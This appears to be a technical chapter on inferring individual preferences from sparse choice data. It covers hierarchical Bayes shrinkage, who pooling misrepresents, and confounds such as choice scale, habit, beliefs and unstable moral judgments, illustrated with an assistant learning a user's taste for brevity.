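Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, tested hierarchical Bayes on the short purchase histories of 98 people who chose among four yogurt brands. They set aside each person's last three purchases and predicted them from the earlier ones. A logit model with the same coefficients for everyone predicted the right brand 47.6% of the time, and hierarchical Bayes 74.5%.

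They also tried TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables. Given past purchases labeled by buyer, it predicts new ones without estimating taste coefficients. The table shows how often each method predicted the right brand.

| Purchases per person | People | Hierarchical Bayes | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 | 31 | 62% | 57% |
| 11–20 | 33 | 69% | 80% |
| 21–40 | 21 | 89% | 94% |
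| More than 40 | 13 | 95% | 92% |

People in the first row had only two to seven purchases for estimation, and hierarchical Bayes did better than TabPFN there. More data doesn't fully explain the steep rise down the table, because people who buy a lot of yogurt may also be more loyal to one brand. TabPFN's overall lead, 77.2% to 74.5%, is fragile because Liu and Zhang tried 37 versions and highlighted the one that did best on the purchases they were predicting. Five of the 98 people also accounted for about 91% of TabPFN's advantage in average log probability.

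Predictions can be profitable long before they are accurate for each person. *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing* (Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby, 1996) measured the value of information by the revenue from tailoring coupons to each household. Marketers usually chose whom to target by demographics. The study fitted a hierarchical model that related tastes to demographics, then chose each household's coupons using various amounts of purchase data. Using even a fairly short purchase history raised net revenue 2.5 times as much as giving everyone the same coupon. Using a single observed purchase raised it 1.5 times as much, which is a third of the short history's extra gain over the uniform coupon.

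One purchase still doesn't reveal a household's tastes. A shop gains if its coupons are better on average across thousands of households, and each mistake costs it little. But if an assistant shortens one user's answers because of a single choice and guesses wrong, better results for other users don't help that user.

### Shrinkage without sampling

Shrinkage doesn't require Bayesian sampling. Evgeniou, Pontil and Toubia (2007), in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Modeling Consumer Heterogeneity in Conjoint Estimation*, find everyone's coefficients by minimizing a single function. For choice data, it has roughly the form

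$$-\sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid \beta_i) \;+\; \gamma \sum_i (\beta_i - m)^\top D^{-1} (\beta_i - m).$$

The first sum penalizes coefficients that fit a person's choices badly, and the second penalizes coefficients far from the population mean. The matrix $D$ takes the place of $\Sigma$ and allows larger departures from the mean for tastes that vary more across people. Its overall size must be fixed because a very large $D$ would make the penalty negligible. The function is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one.

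For a given $m$ and $\Sigma$, minimizing such a function finds the peak of each individual posterior. For the user who picked the longer answer twice, the peak is at 0.16 and the posterior mean is 0.17. The two methods differ mainly in how they set the amount of shrinkage. Hierarchical Bayes estimates it from the data and the priors on $m$ and $\Sigma$. Evgeniou and colleagues choose $\gamma$ by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts answers left out of the fit.

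Their method was more accurate overall than standard hierarchical Bayes on both simulated and real data, for ratings and for choices. Their standard model used fairly wide second-stage priors, so better priors might close the gap. *Form + Function* (2019), which describes a system for designing products from customers' answers in real time, adopted the method because it needed far less computation for similar accuracy.

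The drawback is that the method returns only one set of coefficients for each person. It would give the assistant the estimate of 0.16, but not the 26% probability that the user dislikes brevity. That probability matters if the assistant is deciding whether to act on the estimate or ask another question.

### Moral judgments from eight answers

Hierarchical models can also estimate the weights behind moral choices. On the Moral Machine website, people choose what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and every option kills someone. A typical session has 13 such dilemmas. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) describes each outcome by 18 features, such as how many of the people saved are old, female or doctors. A respondent's weights on these features are their taste coefficients, and a two-option logit model turns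 them into choice probabilities. The weights follow a normal distribution within a group, with a prior on its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that favours weak correlations.

Kim and colleagues fitted the model to each respondent's first eight judgments and predicted the other five. Eight choices between two options can distinguish at most 256 kinds of person, which is very little for 18 weights, so most of the detail had to come from the group. They compared the model with three simpler ones:

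- One gave everyone the same weights on the individual characters, such as "old man".
- Another gave everyone the same weights on the 18 features.
- The third gave each respondent separate weights, with no group to learn from.

Kim and colleagues varied the group from 4 to 128 respondents. The hierarchical model predicted better as the group grew, while the model with separate weights did not improve. They attribute the hierarchical model's lead over the shared-weight models to accounting for individual differences, and its lead over the separate-weight model to information from the group. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't give the numbers, so it is better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for how reliably eight judgments predict the next one. Even the largest group, 128 people with eight judgments each, is small for estimating the 153 correlations among 18 weights,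 so the prior on those correlations probably still mattered a good deal.

The model hadn't used response times, so they provided a separate check. Among 1,727 American respondents, people took longer over dilemmas in which the model estimated their probability of swerving to be near 50%. This suggests that the model captured how close a decision was. It is weaker evidence about individuals, since some dilemmas may be hard for almost everybody.

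Later work has focused more on which features such models should contain. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, used Moral Machine data to develop a choice model that predicts judgments well but is simple enough to explain. *ConjointNet* (2025), which cites the same data as an example of choices with more than 20 attributes, uses a neural network to learn features directly from survey answers. Better features could improve predictions for everyone without making any one person's weights easier to identify. Kim and colleagues also proposed testing whether weights learned from the car dilemmas carry over to other moral decisions. Their own test used judgments from the same session, so it can't show whether the weights describe a person's moral values more generally.

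## Whom does pooling help and whom does it misrepresent?

Mixed logit posteriors and hierarchical Bayes both pool data, estimating one person's tastes partly from other people's choices. The gains from pooling described so far are averages over many people. People with ordinary tastes get most of the benefit, and people with unusual tastes can get worse estimates than they would from their own choices alone.

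### The weight that is best on average

Let $I$ now stand for the Fisher information in a single choice, so that $T$ choices give an estimate $\hat\beta$ with a variance of about $1/(TI)$. The pooled estimate is $w\hat\beta + (1-w)m$. For a person whose coefficient lies at a distance $d$ from the population mean $m$, its expected squared error has two parts. The noise in $\hat\beta$ contributes $w^2/(TI)$, and the pull toward the mean contributes $(1-w)^2d^2$. Since $d^2$ averages $\sigma^2$ across the population, the average error is

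$$\frac{w^2}{TI} + (1-w)^2\sigma^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w/(TI) = (1-w)\sigma^2$, and therefore

$$w = \frac{TI\sigma^2}{1+TI\sigma^2}.$$

This is the shrinkage weight from the normal approximation, but its derivation uses only variances. It therefore gives the lowest average error of any single weight applied to everyone, whatever the shape of the population distribution.

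Suppose brevity coefficients have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across users, and the assistant asks about pairs of answers that differ by 100 words. A choice near 50–50 provides 0.25 units of information, so a user's own choices get a weight of 0.5 in the pooled estimate after four choices, 0.71 after ten and 0.91 after 40. After four choices, the pooled estimate has an average squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for using only the user's choices or guessing the mean for everybody.

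A user with a coefficient of 2 is two standard deviations above the mean. If each choice carried information of 0.25, the assistant's estimate for this user after four choices would average 1. The exact logit calculation gives 0.83, because choices carry less information when the user's taste is strong. Even if the user picks the short answer all four times, the posterior mean is only 1.1.

The estimates are consistent with Bayes' theorem, because the true coefficients of all users whom the assistant estimates at 1 do average 1. But among users whose true coefficient is 2, the estimates also average about 1. The assistant sees only the estimates, so it can't tell which of the users estimated at 1 have a true coefficient of 2.

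### The break-even distance

Pooling reduces a person's expected squared error if

$$\frac{w^2}{TI} + (1-w)^2d^2 < \frac{1}{TI}.$$

The formula for $w$ implies that $1/(TI) = \sigma^2(1-w)/w$. Substituting this and dividing by $(1-w)^2$ gives

$$d^2 < \sigma^2\,\frac{1+w}{w}.$$

After four choices, the limit is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$ standard deviations, and about 8% of a normal population lies beyond it. The table gives squared errors for other numbers of choices.

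| Choices | Own choices only | Pooled, population average | Pooled, user two standard deviations out | Share of users whom pooling hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 2.72 | 1% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 12% |
| 40 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 15% |

As people make more choices, pooling hurts a larger share of them, up to a limit of 16%, but it hurts each person it hurts by a smaller amount. With a single choice, pooling helps even a user two standard deviations from the population mean, because one choice is weak evidence.

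When tastes vary less, pooling makes estimates worse for fewer people, but the errors for them can be more serious. In the earlier example, brevity coefficients had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and ten choices got a weight of 17%. Only about 1% of users lie beyond the break-even distance. But a user with a coefficient of −0.4 would on average get an estimate of about +0.3, so the assistant would shorten answers for someone who wants longer ones.

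These calculations assume that an estimate from the user's choices alone is usable, but after a few choices it often isn't. A user with a coefficient of 2 has a 60% chance of picking the short answer in all four of four choices, and the maximum likelihood estimate is then infinite. In practice, a better pooling method would help such a user more than no pooling.

### The Clemente problem

A baseball dataset well known to statisticians shows this trade-off. In 1970, Roberto Clemente got a hit in 40% of his first 45 times at bat, the best record among 18 players whose average was 26.5%. In *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, Pericchi and Pérez (2026) compare ways of predicting the players' averages for the rest of the season. Standard shrinkage cut the mean squared error by 71% compared with using each player's own early average, but it predicted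 29.0% for Clemente, who went on to hit 34.6%.

His early average was wrong by almost the same amount in the other direction, so shrinkage made his prediction only slightly worse. Shrinkage improved the predictions for 15 of the 18 players. The other two whose predictions got worse, Swoboda and Rodriguez, began the season below average and stayed there.

Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on whom the errors harm. Efron (2010) remarks in *Rejoinder* that nobody cares much about 40-year-old batting averages, but that shrinking the estimate for an exceptional drug in the same way would be less desirable. The assistant's case is closer to the drug example, because a user with unusual tastes gets wrong answers every day.

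### When the population has the wrong shape

So far, the assistant has used the correct population distribution. Suppose instead that it uses a normal distribution, but half of users have a coefficient of −2 and half have a coefficient of 2. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance peaks at zero, where there are no users. If a user's own estimate is 1, with a standard error of 1, the normal model lowers it to 0.8. Under the correct model, the user probably belongs to the upper group, so the estimate rises to 1.93.

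Koenker and Gu (2026) simulated this population in *Robustifying Empirical Bayes*. The mean squared error was 1.0 without pooling, 0.80 with the best common weight and about 0.28 with the correct two-group distribution. Pooling while assuming the wrong distribution shape still helped on average, but it missed most of the possible reduction in error.

Pooling misrepresents a small minority more than it would either of two equal groups, because the mean lies close to the majority. Suppose 95% of users have a coefficient of 0 and 5% have a coefficient of 3. The mean is 0.15, so minority users are 19 times as far from it as majority users. If each person's own estimate has a standard error of 1, a normal model gives that estimate a weight of 0.30 and places minority users at 1.0 on average. A model with the correct two groups would place them at 2.0 on average. But the developer needs enough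 minority users in the data to learn that the second group exists, and a sample of 100 people would contain about five.

Tastes can also be skewed, with a long tail of people who care a great deal about something. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives these people too little probability and pulls their estimates too far toward the mean. A lognormal distribution, one of the options that McFadden and Train list for mixed logit, allows for such a tail but rules out negative coefficients. That is useful if everyone likes coverage, for example. But if a few users dislike it, their posteriors can't include a negative coefficient, no matter how many choices they make.

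Two papers on similar models examine how much the assumed shape of the distribution matters. *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution* (2012) reports that a wrong shape usually makes only a modest difference to average accuracy. The exceptions include populations with two types and models that assume a narrower range of values than people have, as a sign restriction may do. *Random Effects Misspecification and its Consequences for Prediction* (2024) finds that wrongly assuming a normal distribution can cause very large bias for individuals, particularly in the tails. These findings are compatible because too few people are in the tails to affect the average much.

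An analyst can't check the assumed shape of the distribution just by plotting everyone's estimates. According to the 2012 paper, the distribution of those estimates may reflect the assumed shape instead of the true one.

### Types of people or a continuous range?

A finite mixture model, also called a latent class model, assumes that the population consists of a few types and that everyone of the same type has identical coefficients. The estimate for one person is an average of the types' coefficients, weighted by the probability that the person belongs to each type. No person's estimated coefficient can therefore fall outside the range of the types' coefficients.

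Andrews, Ansari and Currim (2002), in *Hierarchical Bayes Versus Finite Mixture Conjoint Analysis Models*, compared finite mixture models with hierarchical Bayes on simulated data, where they knew everyone's true part-worths. In each data set, 150 simulated people rated 18 or 27 product descriptions, and their tastes formed two or three clusters with some variation inside each. Goeken, Kurz and Steiner (2023), in *Multimodal preference heterogeneity in choice-based conjoint analysis*, simulated choices instead of ratings, for 600 people in two to four clusters. They also tested two more flexible models: a mixture of normals, which allows several clusters with variation inside each, and a Dirichlet process mixture, which also estimates the number of clusters.

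The table shows the typical (root mean square) error in individual part-worths. The two studies used different scales, so errors can be compared only within a column. The last column gives the share of new choices that each model predicted correctly in the second study.

| Model | Error, ratings | Error, choices | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same coefficients for everyone | 1.134 | 2.466 | 76.5% |
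| Each person separately | 0.784 | – | – |
| Finite mixture | 0.297 | 2.159 | 83.5% |
| Hierarchical Bayes, normal | 0.326 | 1.650 | 83.2% |
| Mixture of normals | – | 2.608 | 83.8% |
| Mixture of normals, number of clusters known | – | 1.826 | 85.1% |
| Dirichlet process mixture | – | 3.091 | 82.4% |

In the first study, both pooled models had less than half the error of separate estimates, even though neither matched how the data were generated. The difference between the two was not statistically significant overall, but finite mixtures did clearly better when the clusters were far apart (0.306 against 0.383) or the ratings were noisy (0.314 against 0.415). Hierarchical Bayes did better when there was little noise.

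But although the finite mixture had lower average error, its estimates also had a narrower range. The true part-worths had an average range of 3.24, compared with 2.91 for the hierarchical Bayes estimates and 2.00 for the finite mixture's. A model with the lowest average error can therefore still make unusual people look much more ordinary than they are.

In the second study, the normal model had the smallest errors even though it assumes a single cluster. Everyone made at least 16 choices, and Goeken and colleagues show examples in which this was enough for the individual estimates to form separate clusters despite that assumption. The more flexible models tended to find too many clusters. The main selection method chose the right number of clusters for the mixture of normals in only 2% of data sets, compared with 82% for the finite mixture.

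Goeken and colleagues calculated the error of each posterior draw and then averaged the results, so wide posteriors also worsen a model's score. The correlation between true and estimated part-worths was at least 0.96 for every model except the one that gave everyone the same coefficients, which suggests that the flexible models got people's relative tastes about right. The winning model was still overconfident, because its 95% intervals contained the true part-worth only 75% of the time. For the finite mixture, which ignores differences within a type, the figure was 1.4%.

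Neither study establishes what to do for an assistant with a handful of choices per user and a few very unusual users. The smallest cluster held 25% of people in the first study and about 21% in the second. Andrews and colleagues found that skewed tastes made no difference, but the skew affected only variation within clusters, a small part of the total. Goeken and colleagues report that in an earlier simulation by Otter and colleagues, finite mixtures did better when there was little data on each person. Flexible models may have a greater advantage on real surveys than in simulations. Across eleven real surveys, Voleti and colleagues found that the Dirichlet process mixture predicted best and hierarchical Bayes second best.

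### When the sample is unrepresentative

A developer might estimate the population distribution from paid annotators, or from volunteers who vote on a site such as Arena, and apply it to a different group of users. If the sample's mean differs from the users' true mean by $b$, the pooled estimates are wrong by $(1-w)b$ on average. With $b = 0.5$ and a standard deviation of 1, this error is 0.25 after four choices, 0.14 after ten and 0.05 after 40. Recruiting more people from the same source would not reduce this error.

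Pooling still helps on average in this situation as long as $b^2 < \sigma^2/w$, which follows from adding $(1-w)^2b^2$ to the average squared error and comparing the total with $1/(TI)$. After four choices, it helps even if the sample's mean is wrong by up to 1.4 standard deviations. But the errors from a wrong mean all point in the same direction, so they don't cancel out across users. For example, an assistant trained on people who like long answers would give almost everyone too many long answers.

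A sample can also have the right mean but too little variety. If the annotators' tastes have a standard deviation of 0.5 when the users' have 1, the assistant gives four choices a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5. For the user whose true coefficient is 2, it would then estimate 0.4 on average.

Revelt and Train's averaging check can detect a wrong population mean. After four choices, the average of users' posterior means will have moved halfway from the assumed mean to the true one. Refitting the population model to these users' choices then corrects the error, except for people who stopped using the assistant because it served them badly.

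### What it costs to protect unusual people

The developer can fit a mixture of normals or estimate the distribution's shape without restrictions, instead of assuming it is normal. This takes data from many people. In the two-group population, Koenker and Gu got an error of 0.33 by estimating the shape from 100 people and 0.28 from 1,000, close to the error with the true shape. When the population really was normal, estimating the shape raised the error from about 0.50 to 0.56 with 100 people, but only to 0.51 with 1,000.

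Efron and Morris proposed rules in 1971 that compromise between the pooled estimate and the person's own. In one version, each person's estimate shrinks as usual but never moves by more than a fixed amount. With $w = 0.5$ and a limit of about one standard deviation, a person whose own estimate is 4 moves to 3 instead of 2. In Koenker and Gu's simulations, this limit raised average squared error from 0.50 to 0.53, but nobody's expected squared error exceeds about 2, however unusual they are. With ordinary shrinkage, expected squared error is 4.25 for someone four standard deviations from the mean and has no upper limit.

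**Heavier tails.** A population distribution with heavier tails than the normal makes extreme values more plausible, so it pulls extreme estimates less strongly towards the mean. Pericchi and Pérez point out that increasing the variance would not have this effect, because it weakens shrinkage for everyone in equal proportion. With a heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, their prediction for Clemente rose from 29.0% to 31.4%, and the mean squared error for all 18 players fell by 5%. However, the version with the lowest overall error predicted only 29.1% for him, so better average accuracy didn't guarantee a better prediction for the exceptional player. Two standard model-comparison criteria slightly favoured the normal distribution, so an analyst relying on them would have missed the improvement.

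Heavy tails are riskier with choices than with batting averages. For a user who picks the short answer every time, only the population distribution keeps the estimate finite. A Cauchy distribution's tails are too heavy to do this, so the posterior mean is infinite. A t distribution with four degrees of freedom avoids the problem, but it barely changed the error in Andrews and colleagues' simulations (0.325 against 0.326).

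Suppose covariates explain a quarter of the variance in tastes, and the assistant shrinks each user's estimate toward the average of their own group. After four choices, the average squared error falls from 0.50 to 0.43. For a user with a coefficient of 2 whose group averages 1, the average estimate improves from 1.0 to 1.4. If the same user's group averages 0, the average estimate drops to 0.86, because tastes vary less within groups than across the population and the assistant therefore shrinks more strongly. Covariates thus help people who are unusual in the same way as their group and hurt those who differ from it. The bank survey and the travel data suggest that demographics explain much less than a quarter of the variance.

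For the user with a coefficient of 2, raising the average estimate from 1 to 1.5 takes about 12 choices instead of four, and more if the information per choice is below 0.25. The assistant could ask extra questions only of people who look unusual, but four choices identify them poorly. In this population, 26% of users would make the same choice all four times, and only about a fifth of those users lie beyond the break-even distance. Asking everyone in that 26% eight more questions would add about two questions per user across the whole population.

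## What else can look like a difference in values?

Two users who want different things can make the same choices, because they also differ in how carefully they choose, what they notice, what they are used to and what they believe. So far, the assistant has treated lasting differences between people's choices as differences in taste. If it mistakes one of these other differences for a difference in taste, it may predict a user's choices well and still serve the user badly.

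### Strong tastes or careful choices

Suppose two users both pick the short answer 77% of the time when it saves 300 words and loses three points. One has strong tastes but chooses somewhat erratically, while the other has tastes half as strong but chooses twice as carefully. Choices identify only the product $\beta_i = \mu_i\alpha_i$ of a person's scale $\mu_i$ and tastes $\alpha_i$, so both users have coefficients of 1.0 for brevity and 0.6 for coverage.

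Ratios of coefficients can still be compared across people, but these users' choices don't show which of them would mind more if the assistant got it wrong. This doesn't matter when an assistant is choosing an answer for one user, but it does when a developer averages coefficients across users, because careful choosers then get more influence than erratic ones. Averaging the ratios instead can also fail, because the mean ratio is undefined if the coefficient in the denominator follows a distribution that overlaps zero, as any normal distribution does (Hess and Train 2017, *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*).

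When scale varies across people, all of a person's coefficients rise or fall together. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, built a model around this pattern:

$$\beta_i = \mu_i a + \big[\gamma + \mu_i(1-\gamma)\big]\,\tilde\alpha_i.$$

Here $a$ contains the average tastes, $\tilde\alpha_i$ contains the person's departures from them, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how much scale also multiplies those departures. On each of ten data sets, models with varying scale beat the usual mixed logit on two criteria that reward fit and penalize extra parameters. Fiebig and colleagues argue that such models can account for both consumers who choose almost entirely by one attribute and consumers who choose nearly at random.

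Hess and Train reply that the model doesn't measure scale. Most applications assume that the elements of $\alpha_i$ are uncorrelated, so the scale parameter has to account for all correlation between coefficients, whatever its source. For example, suppose tastes for brevity and coverage have the means and standard deviations used earlier (0.5 and 0.3 for brevity, 0.3 and 0.2 for coverage) and a correlation of −0.6. If scale varies independently with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation between the two measured coefficients is only −0.07. An analyst would conclude that liking brevity is almost unrelated to liking coverage. A model that allows both varying scale and correlated tastes can separate them only through the shapes it assumes for their distributions.

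The result on ten data sets therefore shows that a single parameter captures much of the correlation between coefficients, but it doesn't show that scale causes that correlation. Hess and Train also cite a later comparison by Keane and Wasi, again on ten data sets, in which the best-fitting model sometimes had full correlations, sometimes only the correlations that scale produces, and sometimes no correlations. Hess and Train advise estimating the full set of correlations where possible and not attributing them to any one source.

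*MixDPO* has the same problem. It multiplies one shared reward function by a random preference strength that is always positive, so two annotators can differ in how firmly they prefer an answer but not in which answer they prefer. On PRISM, a collection of judgments from more than 1,500 annotators chosen for their diverse values, letting the strength vary raised the win rate of a small model, Pythia-2.8B, against a baseline from 51% to 60% or 62%, depending on the assumed distribution of strengths, as scored by an AI judge. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, one distribution raised the win rate from 69% to 72% and the other lowered it to 58%.

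*MixDPO* also uses the estimated variance of strength to measure how much preferences differ within a dataset, but this variance can reflect other things. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer A by a utility difference of 2, and 20% prefer answer B by the same amount. A then gets 73% of the choices, which a model with one shared reward function would fit as a mild preference for A. The variance may be a useful warning that one reward function fits poorly, but it can't show whether annotators were unsure or disagreed.

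### What people notice and how they decide

A user has a coverage coefficient of zero if they don't care how many points an answer covers, or if they never read far enough to find out. In the second case, they might choose differently if the interface listed the points at the top.

Occasional inattention is harder to spot because it looks like a weak taste. Suppose a user puts a weight of 0.6 on each point an answer covers but notices coverage in only half of their comparisons. Given two answers of equal length, one with three more points, they pick the fuller one 68% of the time. A fully attentive user with a weight of 0.25 would pick it equally often. With a difference of six points, the inattentive user picks the fuller answer 74% of the time and the attentive one 82%, but it would take roughly 100 such choices to tell the two users apart.

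People may also choose without adding up weighted attributes. Under a lexicographic rule, a person chooses by the most important attribute and looks at the next one only to break ties. A user who always picks the shorter answer, however little it saves, follows such a rule. If the answers the assistant offers always differ by at least 100 words and at most three points, that user's choices will look just like those of someone with weights of 10 per hundred words and 1 per point. But if the shorter answer saves five words and loses three points, the first user still picks it, while the second picks the longer answer 92% of the time.

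Fitting a logit model does not by itself reveal this, because it returns the closest Bradley–Terry model either way, as Pukdee and colleagues showed. The fitted weights can predict choices well for the kinds of pairs in the data but badly for new kinds.

### Habit mistaken for taste

People who have done something before are often more likely to do it again. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, distinguishes two explanations: heterogeneity, where lasting differences between people make some of them more likely to act that way every time, and state dependence, where doing it once changes how likely a person is to do it again. Keane (1997) explains why heterogeneity can look like state dependence in shopping data. Someone who bought a brand last time is more likely to be a person who prefers it, and so more likely to buy it now, even if the earlier purchase had no effect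 on them.

In one population of users, half pick the short answer 80% of the time and half pick it 20% of the time, whatever they chose before. In another, everyone picks at random the first time and then repeats their previous choice 68% of the time. After two choices per user, the populations are indistinguishable, with 34% of users in each picking the short answer twice. A third choice separates them, because the order of choices matters only in the second population, where users form habits.

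| Three choices | Lasting tastes | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Short, short, short | 26.0% | 23.1% |
| Short, short, long | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Short, long, short | 8.0% | 5.1% |

In real data, repeat purchases often reflect both differences in taste and the effect of past purchases. *State dependence and alternative explanations for consumer inertia* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2010) examines purchases of margarine and refrigerated orange juice. Shoppers tended to buy the same brand again even after the analysis allowed flexibly for differences in taste and for temporary preferences that carry over between purchases. The pattern was consistent with loyalty, in which buying a brand makes people like it more, but not with the effort of searching for alternatives or with learning about quality.

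If loyalty is the right explanation, a habit can become a preference. A user who has grown used to short answers may really prefer them now, but might have come to prefer long ones if the assistant had started with those. We can't tell from the user's choices whether the assistant should serve a preference it helped to create.

Habit is also hard to measure because records usually begin after it has formed, so the first recorded purchase depends on earlier ones that the analyst can't see. Simonov, Dubé and colleagues, in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, found that common shortcuts can distort the estimated effect of habit by a factor of 2 to 2.5, even when the purchase records are fairly long. They propose treating each person's unknown starting point as one more quantity to draw in the sampler. An assistant faces the same difficulty with a new user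 who has spent a year with a different assistant.

### Beliefs mistaken for tastes

Some users may pick long answers because they think longer answers are more accurate. Suppose one user enjoys detail for its own sake and has a brevity coefficient of −0.2. Another likes brevity, with a coefficient of 0.3, but believes that cutting a hundred words loses accuracy worth 0.5. Both behave as if their coefficient were −0.2, so when two answers have equal coverage and one is 300 words shorter, each user picks the shorter one 35% of the time. If the assistant convinces both users that the two answers are equally accurate, the first user's choices stay the same, but the second picks the shorter answer 71% of the time.

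Opposite wishes can even lead to the same choice when beliefs also differ. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Alice holds a full house and must decide whether to call Bob's bet. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and believe, from the odds of the cards, that her hand is better. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and believe from his confidence that his hand is better. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would help distinguish these explanations, but an assistant rarely knows what its user believes about each answer.

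Mistaken beliefs can make a person's values easier to infer if the observer knows about them. *Human irrationality*, a paper from 2021, gives an example in which a rational person avoids a hole whatever the nearby rewards are worth, while an optimist risks falling in to reach the larger reward. An observer who assumes the optimist is rational may conclude that the optimist doesn't mind falling in. An observer who knows about the optimism learns more from the optimist than from the rational person, whose path is the same whichever reward is larger.

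### When the same person answers differently

All of these examples assume that a person's tastes stay the same while the assistant studies them. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how often people change their answers to the same question. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants answered 60 questions about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second, which used more complicated patient profiles and asked the six questions twice per session.

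Boerstler and colleagues measured the stability of a person's answers to a repeated question as the share that matched that person's most common answer. In the first study, the questions meant to be controversial had stabilities of 90% to 95%. In the second, stability was at least 99% for three easy questions, on which almost everybody agreed, and 86%, 86% and 88% for three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 people in that study gave the same answer every time to every repeated question.

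This limits how well any model can predict. If a person answers a question with the same probabilities each time, the best forecast is their usual answer. On the three controversial questions, this forecast would be right 86% to 88% of the time. Those figures are slightly too high, because even someone who flipped a coin 20 times would match their own most common answer 59% of the time on average, rather than 50%. An assistant that had seen only one earlier answer to the same question, and predicted a repeat, would be right about 80% to 83% of the time if the answers were independent. The limit depends heavily on the questions, and would be about 93% on a test split equally between the easy and controversial ones. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know how close the choices were.

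Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the reversals. On each controversial question in the second study, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1. People also changed their answers more often when the weights fitted to their choices gave the two patients similar scores. A logit model with fixed tastes predicts this, since noise matters most when utilities are close.

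Boerstler and colleagues conclude that people may change how they decide from one session to the next. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, the predictions of two models of the same person matched 80% of the time on average. When they simulated someone who always followed the same lexicographic rule, the predictions matched 89% of the time. But the simulated person made no random errors, which would lower the match rate even for someone with fixed tastes, so the gap doesn't establish that anyone's tastes changed.

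They also found that models of different people agreed 73% of the time, which would make people only slightly more consistent with themselves than with others. But this comparison understates individual differences, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used only one session each and so had much less data.

A better test of whether tastes shift is to compare how often repeated answers match within a day and across days. Suppose one user always picks the short answer with probability 0.65. Another picks it with probability 0.9 on busy days and 0.4 on quiet ones, and half of this user's days are busy. Two answers from different days match 54.5% of the time for both users, but two answers from the same day match 54.5% of the time for the first user and 67% for the second. An assistant that sees ten choices in one sitting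 could easily mistake the second user's busy-day preference for a lasting one.

Questions can also change the answers that follow. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people offered different prices for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and others in which the order of questions changed how people described their values. In such cases, the person may not have a settled taste before the assistant asks about it.

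The exact ceiling may not carry over to other decisions. There were few participants, most were American, and none had a personal stake in who got the kidney. But Boerstler and colleagues cite a similar result for moral dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their judgment.

### Can behaviour separate what people want from how they decide?

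For most of these confounds, some new question or experiment would give different results for the two users. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an ambiguity that would remain even if the assistant knew what a person would do in every possible situation. They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner would always turn that reward function into that behaviour.

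For a user who always picks the shorter answer, these three explanations fit perfectly:

- The user wants nothing, and their planner picks the shorter answer regardless.
- The user gets a reward for doing exactly what they do, and their planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The user gets a penalty for doing exactly what they do, and their planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

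Scientists usually reject such explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Given the simplest pair that fits the behaviour, a few extra lines of code can run it to reproduce the behaviour and then repackage the result as any of the three explanations above, so each is almost as simple as the simplest possible explanation. The same is true of an explanation that reverses both parts of a sensible one, so that the person wants the opposite of everything they seem to want and is systematically bad at getting it.

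They also argue that the explanation people would accept is much more complicated than these, because it has to specify which patterns of behaviour are biases. For example, paying more after seeing a high number is a bias, but paying more for better chocolate is not. This step is weaker, and they offer it as a conjecture, since a complicated account of someone's mind could still be the shortest program that generates their behaviour. Even then, the reversed explanation remains a problem. It takes only slightly more code than the original, so a preference for simplicity counts only slightly against it, and no behaviour can count against it.

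One could reply that we can ignore such strange planners because people usually do roughly what serves their goals. The logit model already assumes this by making the option with higher utility more likely. This assumption rules out the reversed user, and limiting utility to a few attributes rules out a reward for doing whatever one does.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well an assumption of this kind works. They simulated agents moving around small grids with rewards on some squares. Some agents planned perfectly and others were short-sighted, gave in to temptation or misjudged risks, and each kind also had a noisy version. A neural network learned the agents' planner and rewards together from 8,000 examples of their behaviour. The researchers scored the inferred rewards by how much true reward an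 ideal planner would earn by pursuing them, as a share of the maximum.

| Assumption about the agent | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67% |
| Rational with random errors | 80% |
| Close to rational, with biases learned from data | 86% |
| None | 3% |

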